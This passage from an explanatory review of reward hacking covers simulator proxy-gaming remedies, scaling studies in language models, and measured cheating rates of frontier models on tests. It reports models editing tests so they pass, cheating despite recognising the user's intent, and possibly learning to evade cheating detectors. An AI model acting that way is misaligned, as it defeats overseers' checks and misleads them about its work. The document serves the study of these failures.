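| Worst-case training | −750 | −11.01 | −48.2 |
| Worst-case training, known quantities | −675 | −9.90 | Not tested |

Worst-case training has no clear advantage on the true reward in these tasks. The original distance penalty did best in traffic. In the epidemic task, the agent trained with that penalty scored below the reference, so in this rerun it was gaming its proxy despite the penalty.

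The agent with the highest epidemic score incurred political cost. It was trained with worst-case training over known quantities and earned a proxy reward of −5.93 and a true reward of −9.90, so it lost about 4 points to early restrictions, but it gained more than that on the other reward terms.

Worst-case training also needs a value for r, which nobody knows without some access to the true reward. Liu and colleagues tried nine values in each task and kept the one with the best worst-case score. This method doesn't use the true reward, which is an advantage over the way Laidlaw and colleagues chose their strengths. The chosen value beat the reference in all three tasks, but most of the other values did not. Across the 27 combinations of task and r, worst-case training beat the reference in 8, while the distance penalty did so in 15. With r = 0.1 in traffic, the agent scored −1,428, again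 worse than the policy it had started from, even though the penalty was strongest there.

### Repairing the proxy from comparisons

Both of those methods leave the flawed proxy as it is and limit what the agent can do with it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues try to fix the proxy. Their method, preference-based reward repair, learns a correction g for each step, so that the agent trains on P + g. It repeats this loop:

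1. Train a policy on the current reward, which is initially just the proxy.
2. Run this policy and a reference policy.
3. Ask a judge which run is better in pairs made up of one run from each policy.
4. Fit g to all the judgements collected so far, and return to the first step.

Comparing against the reference makes the judgements informative. If both runs came from a ramp-blocking policy, both would have a parked car, so the judge's choice between them would reveal little about parking.

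The correction is a neural network that minimises a loss with three terms:

L = L_pref + λ₁ × (mean of g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)² over pairs the proxy ranks correctly) + λ₂ × (mean of g(preferred run)² over pairs it ranks wrongly)

Here τ₁ and τ₂ are the two runs in a pair, and g of a run is the discounted sum of its corrections. The first term, which is standard in learning from human feedback, is small when the corrected reward makes the judge's choices likely. The probability of preferring τ₁ is 1 / (1 + e^−x), where x is the corrected return of τ₁ minus that of τ₂. The second term discourages corrections to runs that the proxy already ranks correctly.

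The third term affects how the network fixes a mistake. Suppose, using the eleven-car figures, that the proxy gives 22.7 points to a run with a parked car and 19.5 to one with smooth merging, and the judge prefers merging. The correction could raise the merging run's score or lower the parking run's. The third term penalises raising the merging run's score, so the network will tend to lower the parking run's. With a correction of −5, the parking run has 17.7 points, and the modelled probability that the judge prefers the merging run is about 86 per cent.

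Lowering the reward for the bad run is usually safer than raising it for the preferred run, which may be only mediocre. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the standard loss alone, the corrected reward gave too much credit to the reference policy's own poor actions, and performance was lower and less stable. Their loss suits proxies that reward bad behaviour too much. Other proxies penalise good behaviour, as when the cost of insulin counts against treatment that a patient needs. For these proxies, the team gradually reduces λ₁ and λ₂ so that the judgements eventually dominate.

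### How well the repairs worked

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues averaged their results over three random seeds. Within their preference budgets, the repaired rewards produced policies that beat the reference policy in all three simulators and in the tomato grid. Reward repair matched or beat every alternative they tried, including Laidlaw and colleagues' penalties, learning a reward from scratch, and correcting the proxy without a reference policy. The advantage was statistically significant at some stage of training in every task except traffic, where learning from scratch did about as well after the first two updates.

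The method also seems to depend less on the quality of the reference policy. It still matched or beat the alternatives when the reference was a randomly initialised network, because the reference only has to give the judge a contrast with the bad behaviour. A distance penalty would tie the agent to that random policy.

A program judged all of these runs in place of people, using the true reward with some random error. This is common practice in this kind of research, and recruiting enough experts would have cost too much. But it removes some of the difficulty that human judges would face. The program takes account of political cost and of every minute a driver waits, while a traffic engineer might not notice that cars waited two minutes too long on the ramp, and a doctor would have to compare two records of 5,760 insulin doses. Human judges can also be misled, as they were by the robot hand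 hovering in front of the camera.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once the trained policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference. The proof assumes a judge who never makes mistakes, so it doesn't strictly cover the experiments.

The researchers also checked whether the final reward stayed safe under further training. In the traffic and epidemic tasks, the policies did as well or better. In the glucose task, longer training eventually made the patient's health worse. The repaired reward was still a proxy, and the judge had compared only behaviour from shorter training. Another round of comparisons might correct the new fault, but a designer would first have to notice the decline.

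### How far the results carry over

All three groups tested their remedies on proxies already known to cause harm. Laidlaw and colleagues also tuned their training settings to make sure that agents trained without a penalty would game the proxy. This is a reasonable way to test whether a remedy works, but it can't show how much the remedy worsens performance when the proxy is harmless. None of the groups reports a test on the four proxies that did no harm in 2022. With one of these, the pacifist reward in Riverraid, a larger agent learned to fly better than smaller ones did, and a penalty for straying from a mediocre pilot might have prevented that.

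The tasks also came with usable reference policies, since engineers had decades of work on driver models and insulin controllers to draw on. A distance penalty doesn't help when there is no acceptable policy to stay close to. Reward repair is more promising in those cases, provided that someone can tell good runs from bad ones.

The experiments don't test whether larger networks still do worse than smaller ones under these remedies, although that comparison is what made proxy gaming look so worrying. Laidlaw and colleagues used one network size for each task: two layers of 128 units for the epidemic, four layers of 512 for traffic, and a recurrent network with three layers of 64 for glucose. Liu and colleagues copied those sizes, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report no variation in size in their main experiments.

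A larger policy network might estimate the consequences of its actions better and avoid the penalty by staying close to familiar behaviour, or it might find behaviour that the discriminator can't distinguish from the reference. In the traffic task, the policy already has about 12 times as many connections between its hidden layers as the discriminator, and enlarging only the policy would widen that gap. The decline in the glucose task after longer training suggests that extra optimisation can still defeat a repaired reward, but this evidence comes from one task and concerns training time rather than network size.

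Researchers could test this in the existing simulators by training networks across the range of sizes Pan and colleagues used, with and without each remedy. They could fix the strength of the penalty in advance and repeat each combination enough times to distinguish a trend from chance.

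## Does the pattern hold for language models?

Several groups have trained language models of different sizes against flawed rewards, and their results disagree. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) sorts the published trends by type of risk. Among its entries for reward hacking, only Pan and colleagues' own experiment shows gaming getting worse with capability. In the entries from language models, gaming either falls with size or hardly changes, but most of the comparisons cover only two to five sizes.

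### A reward model in place of people

Developers often train a language model against a *reward model*, a network that predicts human preferences. Checking the result against real preferences takes a great many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided this by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the people. It compared pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of its choices. A small model's score was the proxy reward and the large model's score was the true reward, so both were available for every answer. (Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model task used a similar pair of networks.)

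They optimised the proxy in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. The other method was ordinary reinforcement learning with PPO. They measured how far each method had moved the policy from its starting point as d, the square root of the KL divergence, and fitted a curve to the true reward for each:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

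Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in true reward over the starting policy. α determines the early gains, and β determines how strongly over-optimisation reduces the true reward. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain from best-of-n is 0.8 at d = 1, peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, and returns to zero at d = 5. Beyond that point, the answers are worse than the starting policy's.

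Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and the curve then accurately predicted results up to n = 60,000. The decline here is smooth and predictable, unlike the sudden drops Pan and colleagues reported.

Larger reward models made gaming less harmful. β shrank steadily as reward model size increased, so the true reward peaked later and higher. In the best-of-n formula, halving β while α stays fixed doubles both the distance to the peak and its height.

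Enlarging the policy made much less difference. With the reward model held at 12 million parameters, a 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher true reward than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation. But the true reward peaked at almost the same distance for both, and the gap between proxy and true reward was nearly identical. The researchers had expected the larger policy to over-optimise faster. A second comparison, with a 3-billion-parameter reward model, gave similar results.

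This is some evidence, though not strong evidence, against a simple rule that larger policies game more. The larger policy is only five times the size of the smaller one, while Pan and colleagues' networks differed in size by a factor of at least 100. The experiment also used a large reward model as the true reward, so it couldn't detect answers that fooled both that model and the small one.

Later work has mostly addressed other questions. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter model as the true reward, kept the policy the same size, and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The best true reward that optimisation could reach grew roughly in line with √(log M), which rises by only about 40 per cent over that 500-fold range. More data therefore postpones the harm, but with quickly diminishing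 returns.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) varied the policy's size from 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. It used methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Over-optimisation appeared consistently, but Canale notes that the largest model over-optimised less than the smallest.

### Training policies of several sizes

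Three groups published experiments in 2026 that trained policies of several sizes and checked them against a better measure than the one used in training:

- Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained coding models on an incomplete set of tests with known loopholes. A program could pass by returning an object that counts as equal to anything. A complete set of tests gave the true reward.
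- Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer medical questions. A weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, decided which items on a checklist each answer met. Three stronger models from different companies then checked its decisions.
- Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on questions about images, some of which the model should refuse to answer. The reward looked only at the form of the response and strongly favoured refusing. A model with 235 billion parameters judged the responses.

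| Experiment | Size of policy (billions of parameters) | Gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Mahmoud and colleagues | 7, 14, 32 | About 39% of newly credited items early in training, and about 25 points more by the end, at every size |
| Yao and colleagues | 2, 4, 8, 32 | 42.6%, 33.2%, 19.1% and 18.3% of responses |

The percentages in the two rows measure different things, so they can be compared only within a row. Gaming was about equally common at every model size in the medical experiment, and it fell as size increased in the image experiment. Beigi and colleagues give the most detail on a 14-billion-parameter model, which ended up gaming the tests with about 65 per cent of its programs. They also observed that larger models began to reason explicitly about the tests and how to satisfy them.

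The effect of size may depend on how hard the exploit is. Refusing to answer takes no skill, so a 2-billion-parameter model can do it as easily as a larger one. Exploiting a test program takes some understanding of how the tests work. Beigi and colleagues questioned the 14-billion-parameter model at intervals during training. By about step 47 it could describe what the tests would accept, and by about step 103 it could describe how to exploit them. Sustained gaming began only around step 164. A small model that never learned what the tests accept or how to exploit them would be unlikely to game them.

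The training algorithm also matters. Yao and colleagues ran a stress test that gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and deducted 1 point for anything else. Gaming fell from 67.2 per cent at 2 billion parameters to 45.5 per cent at 8 billion with the DAPO algorithm, but stayed at 67 to 68 per cent with RLOO.

In the medical experiment, a better grader made more difference to gaming than a larger policy. When Mahmoud and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with a stronger grader for the 7-billion-parameter policy, the share of wrongly credited items stayed between 15 and 21 per cent and did not rise during training. The larger policies exploited the weak grader's mistakes at a similar rate to the small one but gave better answers, an improvement that a designer who measured only gaming would miss.

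Longer training has had a more consistent effect than larger model size. In the coding experiment, the 14-billion-parameter model's proxy reward rose to 0.86, while its true reward peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. The medical model trained with the weak grader scored highest on HealthBench, a separate medical test, at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Both results match the rise and fall that Pan and colleagues found in Riverraid when they trained an agent for longer.

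### An arithmetic puzzle with an editable test

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents a task in which anyone can compute the true reward exactly. The model has to combine a set of numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. For example, with 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 22, it can answer 3 × 5 + 7. It writes its answer in one file and can also edit a second file, which contains the test.

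The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes and 0 otherwise. The true reward is 1 only if the answer solves the original problem. A model can therefore earn the proxy reward without the true reward by changing the target to 15 and answering 3 + 5 + 7, or by rewriting the test so that it always passes.

When Khalifa and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to eight models, only two learned to cheat. One of those two had 3 billion parameters, while two larger models, with 8 billion each, did not learn to cheat.

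The results changed when the researchers trained the models on worked solutions before reinforcement learning, which is a common preparation. They collected these solutions from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2 per cent of these had passed by cheating. The models hardly ever cheated after this preparation, but several began to do so within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. One model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ended up cheating on 96.3 per cent of problems. As cheating spread, some models stopped using correct methods they had already learned, so the true reward fell.

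Model size again did not reliably predict cheating. After the same preparation, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model almost never cheated, and a 3-billion-parameter one cheated less than 20 per cent of the time. But when the researchers prepared the smaller model on 2,000 solutions, at least 5 per cent of them dishonest, it cheated about 80 per cent of the time. It had already been able to cheat in the first experiment, which had encouraged it less.

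They then tried to stop Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from cheating:

| Intervention | Cheating | Problems truly solved |
|---|---|---|
| Mild instruction not to alter the test | Below 20% | Settled near 40% |
| Strict instruction not to alter the test | Below 20% | Fell to zero |
| Telling the model to cheat in training, then removing the instruction | Below 20% | Fell early, then partly recovered |
| Subtracting 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the reward for cheating | Below 20% | Recovered and kept improving |
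| Removing dishonest solutions before training | Near zero | About 78%, the highest |

A table that listed only cheating would make the strict instruction look like a success, although it left the model unable to solve anything.

The penalties worked well, but a small one leaves an incentive to cheat on hard problems. Suppose a model can solve a problem honestly half the time. It earns 0.5 on average by trying honestly, but 0.75 by cheating with a penalty of 0.25. This may be why larger penalties suppressed cheating better. The penalties also reduced cheating on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, from 38 to 15 per cent of the solutions that passed the visible tests.

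Penalties are unusually well suited to Countdown-Code, because every way of cheating involves editing a file, and a simple comparison of the files catches it. That kind of check wouldn't catch a traffic agent that parks on the ramp, because the agent hasn't tampered with anything. Removing bad examples wouldn't help either, since that agent learned from its reward alone.

### How often current models cheat

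The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured cheating in cybersecurity tests where models must find a hidden piece of text on a computer system without breaking set rules. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates from 475 runs per model.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
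| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |

The rates for the three GPT models are so close that chance could account for the differences.

The choice of task can matter as much as the choice of model. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tests of OpenAI's o3 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs on a broad set of software tasks, but in roughly 30 per cent on a set of AI research tasks. On one of the research tasks, it eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that the rate was higher on the research tasks partly because o3 could see the whole scoring program. o3's rate ranged from under 1 to 100 per cent depending on the task, while the rates of the four models in the table differ by only 5 percentage points.

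Rankings can also change between testers. GPT-5.6 Sol had a slightly lower rate than GPT-5.4 in AISI's tests, but Forkast reports that METR detected more cheating from Sol than from any public model it had evaluated before.

### Ability to exploit and tendency to exploit

These rates neither confirm nor refute the simulator result, because each one combines two quantities:

cheating rate = (chance of finding an exploit) × (chance of using it once found)

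Suppose a weaker model finds an exploit in 20 per cent of runs and uses it half the time, so it cheats in 10 per cent of runs. A stronger model finds one in 90 per cent of runs but uses it only 5 per cent of the time, because its maker has trained it not to cheat, so it cheats in 4.5 per cent of runs. The stronger model is safer on these tasks. But if its training failed to carry over to a new kind of task, where it still found exploits in 90 per cent of runs but used them half the time, it would cheat in 45 per cent of runs.

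In the simulators, agents that can game the proxy generally do. Nobody trained the traffic agents to leave the ramp clear, so once a parked car earned a higher score, training reinforced parking. Companies train their language models not to cheat, but their methods differ. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI concluded that a model's cheating depends substantially on the details of its training, "and not just raw capability". A comparison between models from different companies therefore can't isolate the effect of capability.

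The tests also measure different things. Pan and colleagues scored each agent on the same reward it had trained on. A finished language model gets no reward for its score on an evaluation, as METR points out, so any cheating there must be behavior carried over from training.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tried to measure the tendency to cheat separately from the ability to cheat. They designed eight settings in which cheating takes little skill. In one, a customer-service agent can improve its ratings by sending the feedback link only to friendly customers. They compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning that teaches step-by-step reasoning. This training raised the cheating rate in every pair, by 32 to 170 per cent. Since the exploits were easy, much of the increase probably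 came from a greater tendency to cheat, although some of the models struggled with the harder tasks before the training and so had less chance to cheat.

They also varied how much a trained model reasons before it acts. All six models they tested cheated more at high reasoning effort than at low, though the error bars overlapped for three of them. This comparison is closer to Pan and colleagues' design than a ranking of companies is, because the model and its training stay the same while its capability changes. The result weakly supports the pattern found in the simulators.

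A model that rarely cheats can also retain the ability to do so. Beigi and colleagues took a coding model that was cheating in 40 per cent of cases and switched it to the true reward. Cheating fell to 3 per cent, but the model could still explain the exploits about as well as before. When they restored the flawed reward, cheating rose back above 25 per cent within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

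Language models also differ from traffic controllers because they have learned about what people want from a vast amount of text, while a controller learns what its designer wanted only through its reward. A language model can therefore recognise an exploit as unintended, and its maker can train it to act on that recognition. Greater capability could then reduce gaming, because a better model is also better at working out what the task was for.

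A model can recognise what the user intends and still cheat. After o3 had produced a plan to cheat on one task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time. According to METR figures in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), o3 cheated on another task in 80 per cent of runs with the original prompt and in 95 per cent when it was asked to use methods the designer likely intended. With 20 runs for each prompt, that is a difference of three runs, so the request probably had little effect either way. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues lowered the rate for every model but one by naming the specific exploit and telling the model not to use it, but a designer can only do that for exploits that somebody has already thought of.

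Low cheating rates are also hard to interpret when a developer has trained the model against a cheating detector because, as METR warns, the model may have learned to evade the detector. Asking the model afterwards can't replace a good detector, since the models in AISI's experiments described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time.
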